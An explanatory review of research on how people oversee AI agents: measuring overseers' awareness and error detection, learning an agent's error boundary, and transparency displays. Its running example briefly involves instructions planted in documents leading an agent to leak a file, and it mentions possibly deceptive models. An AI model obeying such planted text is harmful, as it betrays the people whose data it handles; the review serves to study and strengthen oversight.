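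Studies of this kind usually compare teammates' understanding with each other's, but two accountants can share the same wrong idea of how the agent works. For oversight, the comparison has to be with the real system. Suppose experts draw a map of the agent with ten links, such as "text in documents influences the agent's actions", and the accountant's map contains six of these links and two that don't exist. A simple score divides the number of links the maps share by the number that appear in either map, which gives 6 / 12 = 0.5. This score treats all links as equally important, although the one between documents and actions may be the only one the accountant had to understand to prevent the leak.

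The experts' map could also be wrong. Test results are a better standard for measuring what an overseer knows about an agent's failures. Researchers can measure how often planted instructions succeed against the agent, ask the overseer to estimate the rate, and compare the two numbers.

### Counting the errors people catch

Researchers can also plant errors in an agent's work and see whether people find them, rather than asking people what they know. This tests noticing, understanding and deciding together. It is closest to what an overseer has to do, but when someone misses an error, researchers can't tell from the result alone which step failed.

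The proportion of errors caught is not enough, because an overseer who rejects everything catches them all. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, therefore uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that they flag. The measure d-prime (d′) combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

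Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative. A d′ of 0 means the person flags wrong and correct actions equally often, and so can't tell them apart. Higher values mean the person is better at telling them apart.

Imagine that two accountants each review 100 actions, of which 20 are wrong.

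| | Errors flagged (of 20) | Correct actions flagged (of 80) | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First accountant | 15 (75%) | 8 (10%) | 0.67 − (−1.28) | about 1.96 |
| Second accountant | 10 (50%) | 2 (2.5%) | 0 − (−1.96) | 1.96 |

The two accountants are equally good at telling wrong actions from correct ones, but the second is more reluctant to object, so she lets ten errors through instead of five. Telling her that a leak is far worse than a delay would probably change that, while more training in how the agent works might not. Overall accuracy hides the difference almost completely, since the first accountant judges 87 actions correctly and the second 88. Someone who approved every action without looking would still judge 80 correctly.

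The calculation assumes that a person's sense that "something is off" follows normal curves with the same spread for wrong and correct actions, which is only roughly true. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust such values slightly. A bigger problem is that experiments usually need far more errors than a good agent makes. A participant who finds an error in every fifth action soon learns to expect errors, unlike an accountant who has just seen forty-nine good reports, so the participant may perform better in the laboratory than at work.

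### Scoring confidence

Overseers can't check everything, so they also need to know when they might be wrong. Researchers can test this by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and calculating the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

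Suppose an agent takes five actions, four correct and one wrong, and the accountant states how likely each is to be correct. If she answers 90% every time, she scores 0.01 on each of the four correct actions and 0.81 on the wrong one, an average of 0.17. If she answers 80% every time, the average is 0.16, which is slightly better because 80% of the actions were correct, but she still can't tell which one to check. If she answers 90% for the four correct actions and 30% for the wrong one, the average falls to 0.026.

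The Brier score rewards people both for getting their overall level of confidence right and for being less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. People score best on average by stating what they really believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A single score doesn't separate the two skills, so it helps to look at the individual answers as well. Knowing which answers to be less confident in is the more useful skill for an overseer, because it helps her choose which file to open.

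### The dispute over awareness and performance

Researchers often judge a new display or training course by whether it improves situation awareness. This makes sense only if better awareness leads to better performance, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are connected.

Endsley's analysis of published studies found a fairly strong relationship, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that the analysis averaged only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average across all measures was 0.29, compared with 0.46 after filtering.

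They also criticised how Endsley scored each paper on whether awareness predicted performance. A paper received full marks if even one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test of that size has a 41% chance of reaching significance, but three independent tests have about an 80% chance of producing at least one significant result. The score therefore makes a modest relationship look dependable.

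Endsley's reason for the selection was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", and that most studies include only a few such measures. This is a fair point, because knowing how many invoices remain has little to do with whether the accountant stops a leak, and including many such pairs in the average would make awareness look less important than it is. Endsley's theory also holds only that awareness makes good performance more likely. Endsley had already argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that earlier criticisms of the three-level model were based on misunderstandings of it.

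But Bakdash and colleagues have the stronger argument about the statistics. If researchers count a correlation as relevant only when it is statistically significant, almost no result could count against the theory. They can avoid this by deciding in advance which questions should predict which outcomes.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash et al. (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so on average, differences in measured awareness account for about 7% (0.26²) of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60, so people who score well on awareness perform much better in some settings, but no better or slightly worse in others. Bakdash et al. conclude that improving situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

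*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) sounds more favourable. It combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found that awareness was "moderately positively associated" with task performance. Only some of its 265 effects concern performance, because others cover seven factors that may influence awareness. The two meta-analyses may not disagree much, since researchers often call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate.

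Overseers still need awareness despite the weak average correlation. The accountant, for example, can't knowingly stop the leak unless she knows what is in the file. But because the correlation is weak, a display that raises SAGAT scores by ten points may not help anyone catch more errors. A study of oversight should therefore measure both awareness and errors caught, along with the quality and speed of the finished work, since overseers might catch more errors only by constantly stopping the agent.

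## How people learn an agent's strengths and failures

People build a mental model of an agent from what others tell them about it, from watching it succeed and fail, and from what they would expect of a person doing the same work. Any of these can mislead. An employer may tell an accountant that an agent is 95% accurate without saying which invoices it gets wrong. By watching the agent, she learns only about the kinds of invoice that have come up so far, and only if somebody finds out whether the agent was right. And an agent that can reconcile four currencies may still fail to copy a supplier's name correctly, which a human assistant with that skill could surely do.

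### The error boundary

An overseer most needs to learn which cases the agent gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". Formally, this is a function that takes a case and the system's answer and returns whether the answer is correct. The overseer has her own idea of where this boundary lies, and wherever she is mistaken, she either trusts a wrong answer or overrides a right one.

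Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries. One might fail on every credit note in a foreign currency and nothing else, while another fails on a mixture of large refunds, new suppliers and scanned documents. The first boundary is easier to learn because it is simple, a property Bansal and colleagues call parsimony. It is also consistent. If the agent got only 70% of foreign credit notes wrong, or sometimes failed on ordinary invoices too, the boundary would be partly random, or stochastic. Errors can also look random if they depend on something the user can't see, such as how a supplier's software encoded the file.

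Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas in an online game about an assembly line. Players had to decide whether each passing object was defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which left their earnings unchanged. Accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin failed. Each condition had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter from the analysis to remove people who weren't trying.

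Players generally improved with practice, but their learning was uneven. Marvin failed on all small circles, but after an early loss one player learned to override it only on the small red ones. She kept losing money on small blue circles until she learned to override those too. She then slipped on another red one, and only after that seems to have realised that colour didn't matter. Her first rule was too narrow because she based it on the details of the first failure she noticed. An accountant who catches the agent misreading a Danish credit note could easily make the same mistake by watching Danish suppliers closely while letting Swedish errors through.

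Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Randomness made the task harder still. Players still improved when Marvin failed on only some of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on objects outside it. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern was worth an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a player who understood the boundary perfectly had little reason to accept. The experiment shows that scattered errors make a system hard to use well, but it doesn't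 fully separate that from the system being hard to understand.

The game was also much easier than supervising an agent built on a language model. Players saw a few features and learned at once whether they had chosen well. Invoices differ in many ways, the agent may handle the same one correctly one day and wrongly the next, and nobody tells the accountant about the errors she misses. If the agent is good, she may see only a handful of failures in a year, leaving her very little evidence about where it tends to fail.

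### Predictable failures

If people work better with systems whose failures they can predict, the most accurate system may not be the best one to supervise. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, another paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, argues that predictability may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly argues that a less capable system is "substantially more deployable" in the workplace if its failures reliably follow from identifiable demands of the task.

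There is some evidence that people can use such knowledge to prevent failures as well as to decide when to use an agent. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) planted failures in agents that fought battles in a computer game. One agent stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood this condition chose better when to use the agent, and could also prevent the failure by moving their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. Similarly, an accountant who knows that foreign credit notes confuse an agent can convert them before giving them to it.

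The rule about soldiers was odd, but the researchers had written it, and real failures rarely follow such a clear rule. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of errors affect people working with AI.

### When a better version makes the team worse

Knowledge of an agent's failures can go out of date overnight, when the developer replaces the model behind it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short paper from the same research project as the assembly-line game, is about updating a system without upsetting what its users have come to expect. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

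compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old agent handled 80 of 100 invoices correctly and the new one handles 86 of the same 100 correctly. The new agent still gets 68 of the original 80 right, so its compatibility score is 68 / 80 = 0.85. It also gets 18 of the 20 that the old agent got wrong right. Assume the accountant had learned the old agent's error boundary perfectly, makes no mistakes herself, and keeps working as before.

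| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent gets wrong | 20 | 14 |
| Invoices she accepts unchecked | 80 | 80 |
| Errors among those she accepts | 0 | 12 |
| Invoices she does herself | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, invoices the agent would have got right | 0 | 18 |

The agent has improved, but twelve errors now get through where none did before, because she still trusts it in those cases and no longer should. She also does 18 invoices by hand unnecessarily, which the score doesn't count. Bansal and colleagues found that updating to a more accurate but incompatible version can make a team perform worse.

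They recommend training new versions to avoid errors on cases that users have learned to trust. This could reduce accuracy somewhat if the change that fixed the 18 invoices also broke the 12. The score also treats all errors alike, though a misfiled receipt matters much less than a leak, and it applies only if users had learned the old boundary. For someone who checks every invoice, or none, the more accurate version is better as long as its errors do no more harm than the old ones. An easier remedy might be to tell users which kinds of cases the new version handles worse, so that the accountant knows where to look while she relearns the rest.

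### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can try an agent on every task, so people judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such judgments for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

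For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but they did generalise between questions that seemed related, such as those on chemistry and metabolism. A statistical model trained on the responses put the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People inferred little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one, but an incorrect answer to the easy one made them doubt the AI model on the hard one too.

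These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this can make a stronger model worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic, it gets everything right. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics and ask it equally many questions about all three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

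To see whether this happens with real models, they compared eight of them with the beliefs people would probably form after seeing one answer. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who will use a model only if 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. But the best score on that measure was only 0.392, and the result came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs, so it is weak evidence that larger models are riskier when mistakes are serious. Newer models also answer far more of these questions correctly, so we can learn little about today's agents from these scores. The survey is more useful as a record of how people generalise, though this too may change as they get used to AI.

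### Judging an agent as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make many of these judgements because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. Participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

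In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. But when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box". Presumably they reasoned, as they would about a person, that if it was so good at the hard problems it must be good at the easy ones too. They had little incentive to work out the difference, because on ten problems of each kind, the best policy would solve an average of 14.4 and using only the AI would solve 13.2.

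People can also underrate a system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. In their example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable misunderstanding, because a person might make the same mistake, but advice on baby food would be an unreasonable one. Of the parents who saw reasonable misunderstandings, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones, even though other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless.

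An overseer who thinks this way will worry about the wrong errors. If the agent lists a supplier as "Banana Ltd", the accountant may lose faith in all its work, although the error is easy to spot and may be weak evidence about the rest. Recording an invoice in the wrong month looks like a mistake a tired colleague might make, so she is likely to forgive it, even if the agent does it all the time.

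Current models would solve nearly all of those school problems, so that mismatch has probably disappeared. But *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still describes people erring in both directions, with some assuming that good test results carry over to untested work and others remaining sceptical of a new agent.

### When an explanation backfires

Explaining how an agent works may not correct such misjudgements. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a writing assistant and found that people who understood it better produced letters with more errors.

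The 48 participants had little experience with AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates suggestions and how the text already on the page affects them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had deliberately put a grammatical or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

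The longer video improved understanding, as measured by a short quiz. But its viewers wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the checking program Grammarly, a moderate difference (d = 0.67, or two-thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The researchers had expected the longer video to improve the letters. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, clarity and tone, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.

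An eight-person pilot had the opposite result. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people given the basic video and 11% of those accepted by people given the full explanation. The researchers used this difference to choose the main study's sample size. The reversal shows how unreliable a pilot of eight is, and is also a reason to be cautious about the main study, which had only 24 people per group.

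Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest overtrust as the cause. Learning how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent, so people relied on it more than they should have. Those who saw the full explanation found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some said in interviews that the explanation had made them more confident.

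But the survey's main scales covered ease of use, usefulness, quality, control and ownership, not trust. More trust alone might also have led people to accept more of the assistant's suggestions overall, but they didn't clearly do so. Most participants in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. The researchers suggest that people who knew how the assistant worked may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said and less to the grammar.

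There are more ordinary explanations too. The longer video may have tired people. By chance, 16 of the 24 people in the basic group were native English speakers, compared with 10 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but they don't report the same check for errors in the finished letters. They used a one-sided test for the main result, which is odd because the difference was in the opposite direction to the one they predicted, but a two-sided test would also have been significant (p ≈ 0.025).

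Overtrust is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. It may matter more that the explanation was unrelated to the failures. The video explained how a language model continues a sentence, but the mistakes came from an extra step the researchers had added, so understanding the model didn't help anyone predict when they would occur. Anyone with good English could also spot the mistakes without knowing anything about AI. By contrast, Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it became unsafe. That kind of explanation tells people when the system will fail. It would be more useful for the accountant to learn that text in a vendor's note can act as a command than to hear a general account of neural networks, which might only make her feel better informed.

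### Teaching people where a system fails

Training can show people directly where an AI system fails. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants saw examples from groups of similar cases where an AI system did much better or worse than people, and described each group in their own words. Only half described the groups accurately, but those who did later performed significantly better.

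Because so many people drew the wrong lesson from examples alone, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) also gave people the rule in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program searches for groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and the program refines the description by finding cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. For example, the model first described one group as highways at night in various kinds of weather, then added that the road had little traffic after the program gave it a busy city street as a counterexample.

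Trainees first get a card with basic facts about the system. In the main experiment, the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% for those with one to four. In each lesson that follows, the trainee makes a decision on one case and finds out whether they and the AI were right. Only then do they read the rule for the group of cases it belongs to and look through more examples. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

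This training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. But it had no effect in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Showing people the rules as recommendations, without training, made them do worse. One possible reason is that anyone can see whether a photograph shows a highway at night, but people may be unable to recognise a pattern in a language model's mistakes on, say, legal questions. The second experiment is discouraging for the oversight of agents built on language models, although it used an old model and tested single answers.

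Such lessons also take work to prepare, and a new model could make them obsolete. Mozannar and colleagues needed records of people doing the task with and without the AI. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model itself teach users, by working out what they misunderstand during a conversation. They concede that this is less suitable for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive.

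### Knowing the work

Overseers can also get better results by knowing more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, where expertise meant command of the task at hand, not knowledge of the agent or of programming. In one of the report's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert on a scripting task because she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case.

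A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. Expertise also helped when sessions ran into trouble. Novices had verified success in 4% of these sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, and everyone else in 5–7%. Being a programmer mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in 30% of all sessions, and people in other jobs in 26%.

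Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, in the same month and from the same broad group of occupations, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing different tasks. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A session that goes well because the user caught a mistake may therefore also make that user look more expert. The success ratings also don't show how many errors people missed, because a session can count as a verified success even if the agent made a mistake that neither the user nor the tests detected.

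## Displays that show an agent's state, reasons and forecasts

Training and experience can teach an overseer where an agent tends to fail, but not whether it is failing right now. A transparency display is meant to help with this by showing the agent's state, reasons and expected outcomes while it works. The display should help people understand the agent, but they have to take in the extra information, often while doing something else. Most experiments on whether the benefit is worth the effort have used simulated military vehicles.

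### One recommendation, layer by layer

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as a ground vehicle and an aircraft, for a search mission. The choice depended on how quickly each vehicle would get there, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gave these factors different weights, for example 20%, 40% and 40%. Hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms, changed a vehicle's values for these factors. A program called the Recommender took all this into account and proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

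*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used nearly the same task and added a label showing the program's confidence. Together, the two experiments show how designers can build a display in layers.

| Layer | What the screen adds | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Plan A and Plan B | Nothing, without redoing the calculation |
| Priorities | Larger table rows for factors with more weight | Whether the program has the priorities right |
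| Reasons | "Better" or "poorer" for each factor, and bars with the final scores | Whether each comparison looks right |
| Projected effects | A symbol for every hazard the program counted, and the amount it added or subtracted | Whether it missed a hazard or misjudged its effect |
| Uncertainty | "Highly" or "somewhat" confident | How closely to check the rest |

The layers roughly follow the SAT model's three levels. Suppose the map shows that a storm will delay the aircraft by 14 minutes, but the Recommender adds only 10. If the display shows only reasons, a participant has to work out that the aircraft's bar is four minutes too short. If it also shows projected effects, the 10 appears on the screen, and the participant can compare it with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender overlooks the storm, no storm symbol appears above the bar.

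### Better at accepting good advice

Gegoff and colleagues showed about half of their 193 participants the layers up to reasons, and showed the other half the projected effects as well. Each participant completed 120 missions. The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

People correctly accepted good advice 94% of the time with the fuller display, compared with 88% with the simpler one. To count as correct, they also had to say whether the information behind the advice was accurate. The fuller display also cut the time they took to reach a correct decision from 18.0 seconds to 13.5, and their workload rating from 57.6 out of 100 to 53.0. More information made the task easier, probably because people no longer had to do as much of the work in their heads. Gegoff and colleagues point out that their display used graphics, while many earlier ones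 used text, which takes longer to read.

But the fuller display did not help people reject bad advice. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, participants rejected 65% of its wrong proposals with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. They rejected 76% with the fuller display when the Recommender was less reliable, so the display did not solve Endsley's conundrum. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the details less closely when the Recommender was more reliable, but they couldn't tell whether participants hadn't looked at the details or had looked without understanding them.

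The 2024 experiment found the same pattern. Its 131 students each completed 200 missions with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Half the missions showed only the priorities, and half also showed the reasons and projected effects. With the fuller display, students decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. They also told good advice from bad more accurately (d′ rose by about a third of a standard deviation), because they rejected less of the good advice. The share of bad advice they caught did not change. The article also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to accept more bad advice.

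An accountant with a display like this might save time by no longer querying sound reconciliations, but still send out as many bad files as before. A study that reported only overall accuracy would count this as a success.

### Showing how sure the agent is

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw the confidence label. They learned beforehand that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The label made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did use it. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the program's advice, both good and bad, and took longer to decide.

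One reason may be that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still worth following if you can't check it. The label therefore never changed what an uncertain student should do by default. It could only show them where to look harder, and the fuller display was no more useful on the low-confidence missions than on the others. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, confidence information did make pilots flying in icy conditions less likely to follow bad advice. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it outright was a good rule.

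The researchers also made sure that the labels were accurate, whereas a real agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong.

A display can also show uncertainty about the situation rather than about the agent's advice, for example by stating that it is unclear how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. Mercado and colleagues (2016) included such statements in their most detailed displays. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency in that experiment led to better decisions without slowing them or adding workload. A statement about fog is more useful than a percentage to someone who has just seen the weather report, because they can see which assumption to check.

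### Reasons that people can compare with their own information

Displays help people catch errors in some conditions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with help from an agent called RoboLeader. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants also had to look for threats on camera feeds and answer messages from their commander.

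A third of the participants saw only the suggestion, a third also saw the reason for it, and the rest saw the reason and how old the information behind it was.

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

People who saw reasons accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. Correct decisions overall improved less, and that improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

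Reasons probably worked better here than in the vehicle-choice experiments because they were easy to check. The commander sent messages about whether a hazard on the route was real or had cleared. If RoboLeader gave fog as its reason and the commander had just reported that the fog had lifted, the two statements plainly conflicted. Participants choosing vehicles had to compare several numbers. Even the simplest display also gave them much of the raw information on the map, whereas participants in the convoy experiment who saw no reasons had to guess RoboLeader's.

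Adding the information's age removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a four-hour-old report of a threat may or may not still be true and participants had no good way to tell.

In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions, and seeing the age of the information again seemed to make them less careful. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. An agent's reasons seem to help most when people know enough to test them but not enough to decide without them.

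### Letting people choose when to see more

If detailed displays take effort to read, designers could show the details only on request. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task, one with 73 students and the other with 88. Participants could choose the simple or the detailed display for each mission.

Participants chose the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it. Being able to choose did not make participants more accurate than having either display all the time. In the first experiment it also increased their workload, perhaps because they had to decide whether to look.

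In that experiment, people asked for details mostly on missions they expected to be difficult, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. This is sensible, but it helps only if the agent's mistakes occur in the cases that look difficult. Sending an ordinary-looking report to an approved auditor would seem like a very easy decision, so the accountant would probably not open the details.

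### The US Army study

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a study of helicopter automation, appears to give the strongest warning against transparency. In the study, 24 army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours each completed four 10-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They had to respond to warning lights, follow radio instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at once. An automated system could take over any of the four tasks when it estimated that the pilot had too much to do, and hand it back when the pilot had too little. The system aimed for a score of 80% on most of the tasks, about as good as a novice or slightly better.

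Every pilot in the study tried all four combinations of "transparent" or "opaque" displays and voluntary or forced handoffs. In transparent sessions, an additional panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would take over or hand back a task, and gave pilots some control over how the system decided. In opaque sessions, pilots saw only the automation switches. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the pilot decided whether to make it. When handoffs were forced, the system made them itself and the pilot couldn't overrule it.

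Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and worsened comprehension and projection, while voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension. They recommend that army cockpits use opaque displays with voluntary handoffs by default, and provide transparency only during training, in quieter phases of flight or when a pilot asks for it.

Their published averages support only part of this. The table below shows the main averages. The report reversed the signs of some performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and the table restores the original signs.

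| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

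Pilots' comprehension was lower with the transparent display, but their projection was much higher. They also multitasked better with it and did better on the warning lights, the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly. Their own ratings of their workload hardly differed (p = 0.765 for NASA-TLX).

A labelling mistake can't fully explain the mismatch. If someone had swapped the transparent and opaque columns, the conclusions about workload and projection would be right, but the one about comprehension would be wrong. The report also contradicts itself, stating in one place that transparency worsens projection and in another that it supports it. Until Vogl and colleagues resolve these inconsistencies, the study is poor evidence that transparent displays burden pilots.

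The finding on handoffs is more secure. When pilots decided on handoffs themselves, comprehension rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with the opaque display and from 0.57 to 0.82 with the transparent one. They also did much better on the radio task. But their perception scores fell, and one comprehension question was about which tasks the system had recently automated. Pilots who had made the switch themselves would remember this more easily, which may explain part of the gain in comprehension.

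Vogl and colleagues also say that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Their evidence is mainly that pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks, especially fuel management. Pilots' answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Looking away can be a sign of justified trust, but the system's target was only 80%, so pilots may also have been missing errors.

### What the reviews conclude

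Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields and found that transparency tended to help. Situation awareness improved or stayed the same in the nine experiments that measured it. Workload increased in only two of the experiments that measured it. In several experiments, people became better at judging an agent's proposals, and their accuracy did not fall in any experiment that measured it.

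This is encouraging, but the review counts results instead of combining them into an average effect, because many of the experiments reported too few statistics. Some had as few as ten participants, and an experiment that small can miss a real change in workload. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts.

Other reviewers have reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an earlier review of five experiments, based on four models of transparency, which found the evidence incomplete or inconclusive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a more positive 2023 review, by Sargent and colleagues, as support for the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding workload. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's vehicle-choice experiments and found that fuller displays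 improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, though their two latest experiments did not show better accuracy on their own. Pooling makes the result more reliable for that task, but provides little evidence about other tasks or more experienced users.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they give people different tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefits when participants had to accept or reject proposals, and moderate ones when they supervised an agent and could step in. Results were unclear for participants who only watched. People who only watch give researchers little performance to measure, so these results don't show that displays are useless for monitoring. Only one of the six monitoring experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no differences.

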